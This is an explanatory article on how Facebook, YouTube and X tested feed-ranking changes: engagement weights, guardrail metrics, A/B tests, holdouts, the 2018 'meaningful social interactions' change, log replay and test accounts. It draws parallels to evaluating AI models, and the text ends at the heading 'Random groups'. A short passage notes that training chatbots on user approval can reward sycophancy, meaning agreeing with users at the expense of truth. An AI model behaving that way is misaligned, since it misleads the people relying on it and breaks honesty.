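# How social media platforms tested ranking changes before launch, and what this teaches about evaluating AI models

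## How a feed is ranked, and how a change to it reaches users

A social media feed is the list of posts a person sees when they open Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X or a similar app. Most users have more posts waiting than they will ever look at, so the order of the list largely determines which ones they see. The platform's software computes a ranking score for each post, specific to each user, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Companies often change how they compute the score, and they usually test a change on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone.

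Since 2021, leaked documents, lawsuits and outside research have made part of this testing public. The record includes harms that tests caught, others that they missed, and safety changes that a company weakened because they reduced visits. AI developers make a decision comparable to launching a ranking change whenever they replace a model that millions of people already use. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of the platforms' procedure.

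### The ranking score

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) uses company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaks to reconstruct how platforms usually rank a feed. Automated filters first remove posts in forbidden categories. A fast, rough selection then narrows the remaining posts, potentially millions, to about 500 candidates. The ranking stage scores those candidates, a further step spreads out posts that are too similar, and the user gets the top of the list. Facebook's own short account, *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018), describes the same core process in four parts: the inventory of stories, the signals about them, the predictions and a final "relevancy score".

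In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

score = w1 × P(like) + w2 × P(comment) + w3 × P(share) + ...

P(like) is the probability that this user will like this post if it appears on the screen. A machine-learning model estimates it from what the user, and people who behave similarly, did with similar posts. The weights w1, w2 and so on set how much each kind of action counts. A weight can be negative, such as the one on the probability that the user will ask to see fewer such posts. Platforms also add terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for likely ad-farm pages. This kind of penalty is called a demotion, which means the post stays up but fewer people see it.

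X, formerly Twitter, released more of its code in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying a post's link. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a separate walkthrough of the code, gives the same three values and counts about sixty predicted actions in all. It also explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and that the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. Many users were therefore wrong to conclude from the −234 weight on reporting a post that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their probability needs a large multiplier to affect the order at all.

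Two posts with invented probabilities show the arithmetic.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0.05% |
| Score | | 0.120 | 0.093 |

Without the last action, post B would score 0.210 and win easily. A one-in-two-thousand chance that the viewer reports it is enough to put it second. (X adjusts the sum afterwards, for example by multiplying the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75.)

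People set most of these weights. In Facebook's 2018 formula, a trained model produced the probabilities and staff decided by hand how much each interaction counted, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). At some companies, people choose a single measure, such as retention, and an algorithm searches for the weights that raise it most. Thorburn and colleagues give Google and LinkedIn as examples.

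The weights also change over time. If a designer makes the like button bigger, more people press it and each like means less, so somebody has to adjust the weight on likes. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on X's code, the analyst Mick traced the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 through four changes to −55.72 by early December.

Because the formula has so few settings, each one affects all kinds of posts. Facebook's 2010 formula had separate hand-set weights for types of item such as photos, so an engineer could see which type a change would favour. A new weight on comments, however, affects every post that might draw a comment, from birthday greetings to political insults. An engineer can't tell from reading the change which posts will gain most, so the effect has to be measured.

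### What the company wants to raise, and what must not get worse

The objective is the quantity the ranking system is tuned to increase, here the weighted sum of predicted actions. It is a proxy for what the company cares about. Narayanan explains that a proxy is necessary because nobody can trace a year's revenue or a user's lasting satisfaction back to the choice of one post at one moment, whereas clicks and comments can be measured immediately for every post. Increasing the proxy doesn't always serve the company's real goal. For example, YouTube tuned its recommendations for clicks until 2012, which led to clickbait thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time.

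A top-line metric is the measure by which a company judges its product as a whole. Congressional testimony on the site of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021) gives typical candidates, all defined per user: the fraction of days on which people log in, the number of photos they post, and the time they spend. Tristan Harris, a critic of the industry, told senators in April 2021 that Facebook relied on sessions (the number of times people open the app) and on growth in users active within seven days. The senators then asked Facebook to list the metrics behind its teams' goals and pay. Bickert (2021), a Facebook executive, replied in writing, beginning with the general aim of "building the best app over the long term".

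A guardrail metric is one that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, even if the change improves other metrics. It could be the rate at which users report posts or the rate at which the app crashes. The choice of guardrail depends on who proposes the change. A team trying to increase conversation has to keep harm within limits. An integrity team, whose job is to reduce harmful content and abuse, may instead have to limit any loss of engagement. *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a news report published after the 2020 US election, describes a model that demoted objectionable posts. The model worked in early tests, but sessions acted as the guardrail, and the team looked for another approach because the model lowered them.

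### One change, from proposal to holdout

Suppose an imaginary platform uses the weights in the table, and a team there proposes doubling the weight on replies, from 5 to 10, to encourage more conversation. In a careful proposal, the team states what it expects to happen, which metrics it will use to judge the change, and how much worse each guardrail metric can acceptably get. Writing these limits down beforehand matters because a looser limit is easy to justify once the results are in.

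Engineers next test the change offline. They take logged requests from last week, recompute the scores with the new weight and compare the two orders. Post A now scores 0.170 and post B 0.243, so post B, which some viewers would report, moves back to the top. This test takes few resources and doesn't expose users to the change. But the logs only record people's reactions to the old order, so they don't show how readers would respond to the new one or how writers would change their posts to suit it.

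The team runs an A/B test. Software randomly assigns, say, 1% of users to the new weight and another 1% to a control group that keeps the old one. After two weeks, the team compares the groups. In this invented example, the group with the new weight has 4% more replies and 0.2% more sessions than the control group. It also has 3% more reports per thousand posts viewed, but the proposal had allowed a rise of only 1%.

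The launch review, which may be a meeting or a written procedure, decides what happens to the change. The reviewers can reject it, send it back, or ask for a milder version, perhaps with a weight of 7. They can also launch it unchanged because they judge the gain in replies to be worth the extra reports. Launching it unchanged would be an override, which is a decision that goes against the result of a check. Blocking or weakening a safety change that passed its test for harm is also an override. An override can be correct, since a guardrail may be badly chosen or a result may be noise. Judging an override later depends on whether the reviewers recorded their reason.

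If the change passes, engineers release it in steps, perhaps to 5% of users, then 25%, then nearly all, and watch for faults. They keep a small group, called a holdout, on the old weight for months. A platform makes many changes in half a year. Narayanan points out that when users drift away over that time, the company can't tell which change was responsible unless some comparable users never received it. A company can also set up this comparison after a change has reached most users, which is called a backtest.

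A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested "various versions" of its 2018 ranking system before launch, as it would for "any changes" to ranking. Facebook's internal documents confirm that the stages of testing and launch described above existed. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 of the documents in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, including proposals, experiment results, announcements headed "[LAUNCH]" and a survey of users in a 2018 ranking holdout. One document proposes ways to measure the "collateral damage" that demotions do to people's feeds, which is a guardrail for safety changes. X's published code also has a holdout mechanism that can consistently withhold a chosen percentage of post-and-viewer pairs, though *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found the percentage set to zero by default. This evidence doesn't establish that every change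 went through every stage.

AI chatbots are updated in a similar way. The developer trains the new model on an objective that may include users' ratings of its answers, tests it, and decides whether to release it. Some tests measure capabilities, such as mathematics. Others, called behavioural evaluations, measure what the model does in a given situation, such as whether it agrees with a user who is plainly wrong. Training on users' approval can reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth, much as giving replies a high weight in a feed's ranking can reward posts that start quarrels.

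### Where the evidence comes from

The richest source on the platforms' testing is the Facebook Papers, more than 1,300 internal documents disclosed in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on civic integrity at the company. Eight whistleblower reports to the US securities regulator accompanied them, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023). A consortium of 17 news organisations, including CNN, obtained redacted versions. The technology site Gizmodo then recruited outside academics and a civil-liberties technologist to help review and redact documents for public release. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists the batches released between April 2022 and June 2023. Some papers were held back, including two parts of a series explaining how Facebook measured meaningful social interactions (MSI),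 the weighted count of comments, reactions and reshares that became its News Feed goal in 2018.

The documents that the public can read today have therefore been through Haugen's selection and at least one round of redaction. Narayanan also found few documents in the collection from after the first half of 2020 for tracing the MSI weights.

The papers often contain just one employee's opinion. In a 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", an employee argued that ranked feeds encouraged shallow friendships, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. The papers also include complaints from outsiders. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted an email from the documents in which the head of BuzzFeed blamed the MSI change for the spread of divisive content, and noted that BuzzFeed's business depended on its reach on Facebook. The papers provide the strongest evidence when they report the result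 of an experiment with a control group, because the finding then depends less on the writer's view of the company.

Later material comes from lawsuits. Dozens of US states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in October 2023 over harm to young users, and school districts and families have sued Meta and other platforms. Courts unsealed internal messages and studies from these cases between 2023 and 2026. Much of this material first becomes public as quotations in a complaint, where lawyers pick sentences that help their client and the reader can't see any replies from other employees. A whole exhibit is therefore much better evidence than a line quoted from it.

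Testimony helps fill in what documents leave out, such as who attended a meeting and what they took for granted. Its value depends on what the witness saw firsthand. Haugen could speak about Facebook's integrity work from the inside, while Harris, whose account of sessions prompted the senators' question, had never worked at the company.

Outside researchers can audit a feed without relying on leaks. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment independently of X, switching its ranking algorithm on for some users and off for others. An earlier audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected for them. Studies like these measure what a feed does after launch, so they cannot show what the company knew beforehand.

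Published code has a similar limit. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to release its engagement formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* pointed out that only Twitter could know the results of any A/B tests behind it. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, judged the release heavily redacted and incomplete. As of early 2023, Narayanan knew of only two studies in which a major platform reported the effects of its own algorithms.

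As a result, the record overrepresents conflict. When a team tests a new weight, finds no harm and launches it, nobody writes an alarmed memo and no employee has a reason to leak the file. When a guardrail stops a bad change in its second week, the change never reaches users, so no plaintiff can sue over it. Disputes leave long threads, which leaks and lawsuits make public. The record must also be missing some overrides, because people settled the matter in conversation or never ran the check that would have detected a problem.

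So this evidence can't be used to calculate how often companies overrode their own tests, because no public source gives the number of tests they ran. Twenty documented overrides would mean a rate of 10% if a company had run 200 tests in the period, but 0.1% if it had run 20,000. The twenty would also include only the overrides that became public. Individual cases can still show that a kind of failure happened, and sometimes how, in enough detail to ask whether the same conditions hold elsewhere.

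## Stating the new goal and forecasting what it will reward

A team also uses its forecast of what a new weight will do to choose what to measure. The best-documented case is Facebook's change to MSI in January 2018. The company published a forecast the day it announced the change, and the Facebook Papers include staff notes on how they set the weights and what happened afterwards.

### Setting the points in a month

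Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017. Original posts, such as a photo and a few lines about a dog that has died, had been falling for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz describe internal memos on the fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Facebook was designing a remedy without knowing the cause. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the problem and "never really figured out why metrics declined". Their best guess was that the amount of video and other professional content in the feed was partly to blame.

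The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and wanted a formula by the end of the year. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes a staff note of 21 December 2017 on how the team chose the formula's weights in "a little over one month". The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having a post reshared, which they saw as an exchange between the person resharing it and that person's friends.

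The team also reanalyzed experiments that had given some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. It used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. One argument for weighting comments heavily was therefore that they encourage people to keep posting.

For the first half of 2018, the team gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare with no added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The two news reports disagree on the points for event replies. Metz reports 15 for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 for replying to an invitation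 and 30 for an RSVP.

Suppose one user posts a wedding photo and another posts an insult to the voters of a rival party.

| Response | Points each | Wedding photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 likes = 200 | 20 likes = 20 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | none | 10 reactions = 50 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 comments = 60 | 15 comments = 450 |
| Total before multipliers | | 260 | 520 |

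The insult scores twice as many points as the wedding photo with less than a quarter as many responses. The multipliers can change that result. If friends' responses keep their full value and everyone who responded to the insult was a stranger to its author, the insult's total drops to 156 and the wedding photo scores higher. If they all belonged to the same group as the author, the insult scores 260, a tie. But the multipliers don't lower the score of a quarrel among friends. And because the feed ranks posts by predicted interactions, a post can benefit from resembling posts that started quarrels, even if it hasn't started one itself.

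None of the evidence behind the weights showed whether a comment consoled the post's author or insulted them. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the note mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments. The survey also asked people about feedback they gave or received themselves, but a feed shows the exchange to many people who take no part in it.

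The reactions had the same problem. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook gave each reaction five points because it signaled a stronger emotional impression than a like did. An angry face therefore counted as much as a heart until Facebook reduced the angry face's weight and eventually set it to zero.

### What Facebook predicted

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement, but to make the time they did spend there "more valuable". Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, gave more detail the same day in *Bringing People Closer Together*. He warned that Pages, the public profiles run by publishers, businesses and parties, might lose reach, video watch time and visits to their own sites. He expected the largest losses for Pages whose posts people rarely reacted to or commented on, and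 smaller losses for Pages whose posts prompted conversations between friends.

Mosseri also foresaw that people could game the new goal with "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad others into commenting, for example by asking everyone who loves their mother to type "yes". He wrote that engagement bait was not a meaningful interaction and that Facebook would continue to demote it.

His forecast left out posts that get people talking by making them angry. His examples of posts that would rise were a friend seeking advice, a friend asking for travel recommendations, and a news article or video "prompting lots of discussion". A long discussion under a news article may well be an argument, and the formula gave the article 30 points for each comment whether or not people were arguing.

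Neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz report that anyone at Facebook predicted this before launch, though someone may have done so in a document that hasn't become public. James Barnes, a former employee, told the Journal that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

The company also said less in public about wanting to reverse the fall in comments. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then gave the business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." The two motives are compatible, but they require different evidence of success, because a rise in comments would meet the business aim even if people liked their feeds less.

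Facebook's spokeswoman said that the company ran three tests of the scale before launch, at various strengths, on a subset of users. Metz gives no results from these tests. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought a change this large called for "thousands of different ways of testing it" because it rewired the whole network.

### What came true and what the forecast missed

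Time on the platform fell as Zuckerberg had predicted, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Tests in August 2018 also found that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 in which staff credited MSI with raising the time people spent on their News Feeds in 2018. Both could be true if people spent longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook, or if the two groups of staff made different comparisons. Neither news report has enough detail to settle it.

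Publishers lost traffic, also as predicted. According to the measurement firm Comscore, traffic in the first half of 2018 was down from the previous six months by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local news site Topix. These figures cover traffic from all sources, so Facebook may not account for all of the loss. The Shorenstein Center's *Facebook Friends?* collects other early figures for visits from Facebook alone. The analytics firm Chartbeat found a fall of only 6% across publishers about a month after the change, while LittleThings, a site for women, said it lost 75% of its unpaid Facebook traffic and shut down.

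Mosseri had written that the effect would "vary from Page to Page" and did not estimate its size, so losses of 6% and 75% both fit his forecast.

By October 2018, the research firm NewsWhip thought the damage to publishers was smaller than reported, because they had adapted, according to The Drum's *NewsWhip study downplays fears Facebook algorithm change will kill publishers* (2018). This was good news for publishers, but whether it was good for Facebook depended on how the publishers had adapted.

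Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, described one way in his email to Facebook that autumn. A BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing about race. If all the comments were long enough to count as significant and all the shares were plain, the post earned 545,000 points before multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes. News videos and articles about animals or self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

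Peretti had a business reason to complain, but Facebook's own staff found a pattern that fitted the complaint. In November 2018 a researcher there found that links to BuzzFeed articles got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The pattern also held across 13 other popular publishers and sites. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a controversial headline could produce both, but a publisher choosing what to write next has the same incentive either way.

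Users' own opinions were the most direct test of Zuckerberg's prediction that time on Facebook would become more valuable. Data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had fallen. The change also had benefits. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that the emphasis on reshares and comments outweighed those benefits. Cameron and colleagues list a later document about using a "comment-level survey" to evaluate changes to the MSI measure, which suggests that Facebook went on to collect evidence about the comments themselves.

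The forecast also assumed that people everywhere used Facebook mainly to keep up with friends. In April 2018 staff found that reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and that recommending more video could make up the loss. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped increase sessions either.

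### The complaints from political parties

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on interviews with political parties in Europe. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. According to CBS News' *European political parties complained Facebook is forcing them to take more extreme*, major parties felt the change was pushing them into more extreme policy positions as well as harsher language.

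A party has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. The researchers also didn't name the Polish party, so outsiders can't check its estimate against its posts. The Washington Post tried to check the general claim using public data from the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, in an investigation carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). In that data, both positive and negative posts by the major parties did well at first, but after 2018 negative posts were more likely to get many shares.

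The parties' own behaviour fitted the complaint less well. The opposition party Civic Platform had become more negative in 2015, when it lost power, well before the change. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Dominik Batorski, Sotrender's founder, cautioned that he had looked only at official pages and that much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere. The data therefore supports the claim that attacks were better rewarded after 2018, but gives little support to the claim that this led parties in general to attack more.

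*Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) found a similar pattern in American news, using data from Meta on 35 widely shared outlets from January 2017 to January 2019. After the change, people shared more news overall. Less reliable outlets gained relative to more reliable ones, and articles with divisive headlines also gained.

Shaw's explanation starts with the multipliers that gave less weight to responses from distant people. They made an article more likely to reach people with the same politics as the person sharing it, a tendency that Shaw estimates rose by 117%. Someone who shares a dubious article with a like-minded audience is less likely to be challenged. If this is right, the part of the formula that limited arguments between strangers also helped unreliable news spread.

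These results come from comparing the months before and after the change, without a control group. At about the same time, Facebook also began favouring news sources that users said they trusted, which complicates the result on reliability. A language model and a second model trained on its ratings scored the headlines for divisiveness, and Shaw advises more caution about that result.

Facebook disputed much of the criticism. The spokeswoman told CNN that a "significant amount" of research had gone into MSI, and that it wasn't a "sea change" because ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had grown for decades before Facebook existed.

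Stone's point is sound, but Facebook's data scientists had made the narrower claim that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, because publishers and parties were changing their posts to suit it. The side effects could occur even if voters' beliefs didn't change. Shaw's model holds beliefs fixed, and Shaw cites an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) in which reshared news had no detectable effect on opinions. The three tests before launch don't rule out the side effects either, because a publisher that changes its posts changes them for both test users and the control group.

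### YouTube's switch from views to watch time

YouTube had replaced its goal six years earlier. When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011, his team was using machine learning to increase views. He described the result in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a video with a picture of a punch and a title about a knockout, only to find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If the viewer gave up and tried three more videos like it, YouTube counted four views, and the system appeared to be doing well.

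On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow recalled some panic until the data showed that just as many people were visiting and watch time was rising. Some creators called to say the site must be broken. The change affected clickbait as YouTube intended, and one caller, who had left a job to make what Goodrow called misleading videos, complained of having to go back to work.

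YouTube explained its reasoning to creators in a post that VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* dates to August 2012. The company wrote that more watching was a sign that people were "happier with the content they've found", and reported that total watch time had increased immediately. When it extended the change to search that October, it again forecast more watching, because experiments had shown "less clicking, more watching" (quoted in Whiteside, 2012, *YouTubes’ search is now ranking videos by ‘minutes watched’*).

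Outside figures partly support YouTube's account. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reports that the average time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95 later that year. It also reports that total time on the site fell, which contradicts YouTube, but it seems to base this on the drop in views, whereas YouTube had the actual viewing records.

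The experiments couldn't test the claim about happiness. YouTube had tuned its system to increase watch time and then measured watch time, so a rise showed only that the tuning had worked. To find out whether viewers were happier, the company needed a measure that the system wasn't tuned to increase.

YouTube did anticipate some gaming of the new goal. Some creators had cut their videos short so that more viewers would finish them, and others had padded theirs to add minutes. In the post, YouTube told both groups that this wouldn't help, because it was optimizing for longer viewing sessions overall. It didn't mention videos that people watch for an hour and then regret, or videos that hold their attention with false claims.

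In 2013 YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was developing a measure called "quality watch time", which might help it make up for earlier failures to curb toxic content. It hadn't yet decided how the measure would work. YouTube also began asking samples of viewers to rate videos they had watched, and trained a model to predict the ratings of people it hadn't asked. It could then give more weight to viewing time that people valued.

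The old assumption was still in dispute in 2026, when a Los Angeles jury heard a case over whether social media platforms addict and harm children. Goodrow defended the billion-hour target as a measure of value to users, according to *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026). He also testified that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time", Dawn reported. That may be true of the present system, but it is hard to reconcile with the explanation YouTube gave creators in 2012. The jury reached a verdict in March 2026, and YouTube has appealed it, according to *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026).

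### What to write down before the test

Facebook and YouTube were each replacing a measure that had a known fault. Both were fairly good at predicting what they would lose by switching, but worse at predicting what the new measure would reward. Writing down a forecast can make a team look for the kinds of effects these two companies failed to predict, though the team still won't foresee everything.

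The forecast should identify who gains by gaming the measure. The team can go through everyone who posts, from teenagers to political parties, and work out the easiest way for each to earn points. Under MSI, a comment of five different words was worth 30 likes, so the easiest way for a publisher to earn points was to provoke people. Nieman Lab mentions a 2017 report that had already found that highly political publishers were especially good at making their readers angry.

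The forecast should also cover what the measure wrongly counts as good. Examples show this better than the weights do. Before launch, staff could have re-ranked a week of old posts with the new points, taken the few hundred that rose furthest, and asked ordinary users whether they were glad to see the conversations in the comments. YouTube could have run a similar check by asking people the next day about the videos they had watched longest. Both checks can be done before launch, but they don't show how creators will adapt.

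Finally, the team should write down what result would show the forecast wrong. Time spent on Facebook couldn't test the MSI forecast, because Zuckerberg had already called a fall acceptable and a rise would hardly have worried anyone. The team could have tested whether time became "more valuable" by setting a number and a date. For instance, it might have predicted that by July 2018 users with the new ranking would rate their feeds at least as highly as a control group did, and committed to lowering the weight on comments if they didn't.

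Without such a rule, the response depends on which measure gets worse. Daily users fell in India in April 2018, and by the end of September Facebook had a different mix in place for 11 countries. Users also said that summer that their feeds had got worse, but no agreed limit required anyone to act, and Facebook didn't cut the formula's boost for reshared civic and health posts until spring 2020.

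## Running the test on logs, test accounts and random groups of users

Before launching a change, a company can check its forecast by replaying old logs, running fictional test accounts through the ranking system, or giving the new ranking to a random group of real users in an A/B test. Only the A/B test shows how people respond to the change, but it also exposes them to any harm the change causes.

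### Replaying the logs

Re-sorting last week's posts with a new weight shows which posts would rise, but not how many replies the new order would get. The usual way to estimate the replies is the inverse-propensity estimate, where "propensity" means the old system's probability of showing a given post to a given user. For each post in the log, engineers calculate

reward × (new probability of showing the post ÷ old probability of showing it)

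and then average the results. The reward is whatever the team wants to count, such as 1 if the viewer replied and 0 if not.

The ratio corrects for how often each post appears in the log. If the new ranking would show a post twice as often as the old one did, the log holds half as many records of it as the new ranking would produce, so each record counts double. Here are four invented records from a platform that shows one post per visit.

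| Post shown | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Reply? | Reward × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday photo | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recipe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Political argument | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Football result | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the old ranking, two of the four viewers replied, which is 0.5 replies per visit. The estimate for the new ranking is 2.5 ÷ 4, or 0.625. Four records are far too few for a reliable estimate. Over many logs, though, the estimate is right on average if the old system had some chance of showing every post that the new one might show. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) calls this condition "support".

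If the old system had demoted the political argument so heavily that its probability was 0.001, the ratio would be 400. The estimate would jump to about 100 replies per visit, which is impossible because each visit can produce only one. If the viewer who saw the post hadn't replied, the estimate would have been 0.125. Most logs of this size wouldn't contain the post, so their estimates would leave out its replies.

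If the old system had zero probability of showing a post, collecting more records doesn't help, because the log has no information about how people would respond to it, as *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) explains. Methods that ignore this gap "can fail catastrophically", according to *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020). One remedy in that paper is to consider only posts that the old system might have shown, but this rules out many of the changes a safety team worries about. A team that wants to weaken a demotion needs to know what happens when the demoted posts reach the top of people's feeds, and the log has few examples of that.

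In the extreme case of a feed sorted strictly by score, the top-scoring post had a probability of one of appearing first, and every other post had a probability of zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) found severe bias in existing methods when the old system ranked posts this way. Real logs usually contain some variation. Eckles gave two reasons in written testimony to the US Senate, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (2021): some users were in A/B tests, and platforms sometimes add a little random noise to the scores.

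A platform could also guarantee every candidate post a small chance of being shown. But guaranteeing each of 500 candidates at least a 0.1% chance of taking the top position would use up half of all top positions, and some of those would go to posts the platform had demoted for good reason.

The problem gets worse with more posts. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a system with about a million items, a thousand types of user and a billion log records, where 1% of recommendations are random. Each type of user gets 10,000 random recommendations, so about 99% of the items are never randomly recommended to that type. The example assumes one recommendation at a time, but a feed is a list of posts. Eckles pointed out that a hundred posts can be arranged in more than 10^156 orders, so even an enormous log contains almost none of the possible feeds.

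Researchers disagree about how much companies rely on these estimates. *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (2022) calls inverse-propensity scoring "the de facto choice", especially in industry, whereas *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* argues that it has had little impact on production systems. The two papers may be describing different uses, since the industrial examples in the first concern training a system from logs, not deciding whether to launch it. Replay works best for small changes in the weights, where most ratios stay close to one, and for rejecting poor ideas early.

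### Fictional users

Test accounts avoid the problem of missing records because the ranking system has to produce a feed for them. In 2019, Facebook researchers set up three, representing a conservative American, a liberal American and a user in India. All three engaged only with content that Facebook recommended, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*.

The conservative test account, "Carol Smith", first followed a few verified or high-quality pages, such as those of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump. According to the internal report quoted in VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*, the recommended pages had turned "toward polarizing content" within a day and included conspiracy theories within two days. In less than a week, Facebook recommended QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers.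 The liberal account, "Karen Jones", was shown memes within days that attacked the Republican senator Mitch McConnell as "Moscow Mitch".

The researcher created the Indian account on 4 February 2019 to represent a user in Kerala. For three weeks the researcher followed every recommendation to join a group, watch a video or explore a page, according to The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech*. The groups looked harmless at first, but the feed soon filled with false news, anti-Muslim posts and graphic violence. One image, supposedly of an Indian strike on Pakistan, came from a video game. The researcher reported seeing more pictures of dead people in those three weeks than in their whole life before.

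During those three weeks, a militant attack in Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers and brought India and Pakistan close to war. In *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India*, Saaliq and Pathi (2021) report the researcher's caution that this was not an average period. The researcher still thought the test account showed how such material "could totally take over" during a crisis. The finding doesn't extend to ordinary weeks in India, but it is useful to a company that has to operate through crises.

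A single test account can prove that recommendations are able to lead a user to a particular kind of content. Carol's account showed that Facebook's could take a new user from Fox News to QAnon within a week, which would leave staff little time to intervene. A behavioural evaluation of an AI model can produce the same kind of evidence when a scripted conversation gets the model to do something it should never do.

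But one account can't show how many people take the path. Few real users accept every recommendation, and many would leave a group after the first picture of a severed head. Eckles gave a milder example, in which someone who suddenly sees all of a relative's political posts may unfollow the relative and end up seeing fewer opposing views than before. A test account that keeps following recommendations would miss this response. It could overstate a cautious user's exposure, or understate that of someone who searches for conspiracy theories.

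Researchers learned from the test accounts what to look for. Facebook could then have used its own records to count how many real accounts received QAnon recommendations in their first week and how many accepted them.

These accounts also did not test a ranking change, because there were no matching accounts under a different system. To do that, a team could run hundreds of accounts in pairs, giving both accounts in each pair the same starting pages and clicking rules but only one the new ranking. If twice as many accounts reached conspiracy groups under the new ranking, the team would have a reason to stop before involving real users.

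Facebook told CBS News that Carol's account was "a perfect example" of research that improves its systems, and that it had helped inform the decision to remove QAnon. A spokesperson told Saaliq and Pathi that the Indian study led to "deeper, more rigorous analysis" and to product changes. But according to VICE, an employee leaving in late 2020 wrote that the company had known about the path to conspiracy groups for over a year and had hesitated until recently to ban groups like QAnon.

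### Random groups

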